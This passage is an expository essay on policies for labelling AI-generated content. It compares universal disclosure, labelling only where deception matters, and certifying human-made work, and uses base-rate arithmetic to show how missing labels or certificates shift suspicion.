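The case for labelling all AI content starts from a right to know. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Europeans have a right to know whether AI made or altered "what they see, hear or read", in a statement reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026). The formula also supports universal labelling, since a missing label is most informative when the labelling rate is highest.

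One objection to requiring everyone to disclose AI use is that some people still would not disclose it. The rule would burden honest writers most, make successful evasion more valuable, and put so many labels on ordinary material that readers might stop noticing them. It would also have to set how much AI use requires a label. If correcting one comma with AI were enough, readers could learn little from the label about who wrote the text. If only fully AI-written text required one, many readers would wrongly assume that unlabeled text involved no AI.

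Labelling only where deception matters avoids much of this. California's bot law takes this approach, and the EU's visible labels for deepfakes and public-interest text come close. Readers of a cookery blog may not care who wrote it, but a voter watching a candidate's speech needs to know whether the candidate gave it. The experiment on persuasive chatbots suggests that the rule should also cover a chatbot's purpose, so that a campaign's chatbot must disclose what it is meant to make people believe. The objection is that somebody must decide in advance which deceptions matter, and the people most intent on deceiving have the least reason to comply. Because a deployer could also misreport a chatbot's purpose, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

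Certifying human work instead of labelling AI work would reverse the incentives. Honest authors lose readers' approval when they label their work as AI-made, but human authors would have a reason to seek certificates because a human label attracts approval. Certificates would also help against the liar's dividend, because they offer positive evidence that something is genuine and don't depend on forgers labelling their fakes.

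But certificates raise the same difficulty as labels, this time for people who don't have one. If AI made 40% of the items, and half of the human items but no AI items had certificates, an uncertified item would have a 57% chance of being AI. That would rise to 87% if 90% of the human items had certificates. Authors who could not afford a certificate, or would not let anyone monitor their work, would face more suspicion than before. Some people would also be tempted to commit fraud, since readers reward the human label. If 5% of the AI items in the first example obtained certificates, about 6% of certified items would be AI.

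Writing is also harder to certify than photographs or video. A camera could add a cryptographic signature when it records a scene, which would show that nobody had altered the file since, though not that the scene was genuine. With writing, a person can type out a paragraph that an AI composed, and a record of the keystrokes would look like that of someone copying from their own notes.
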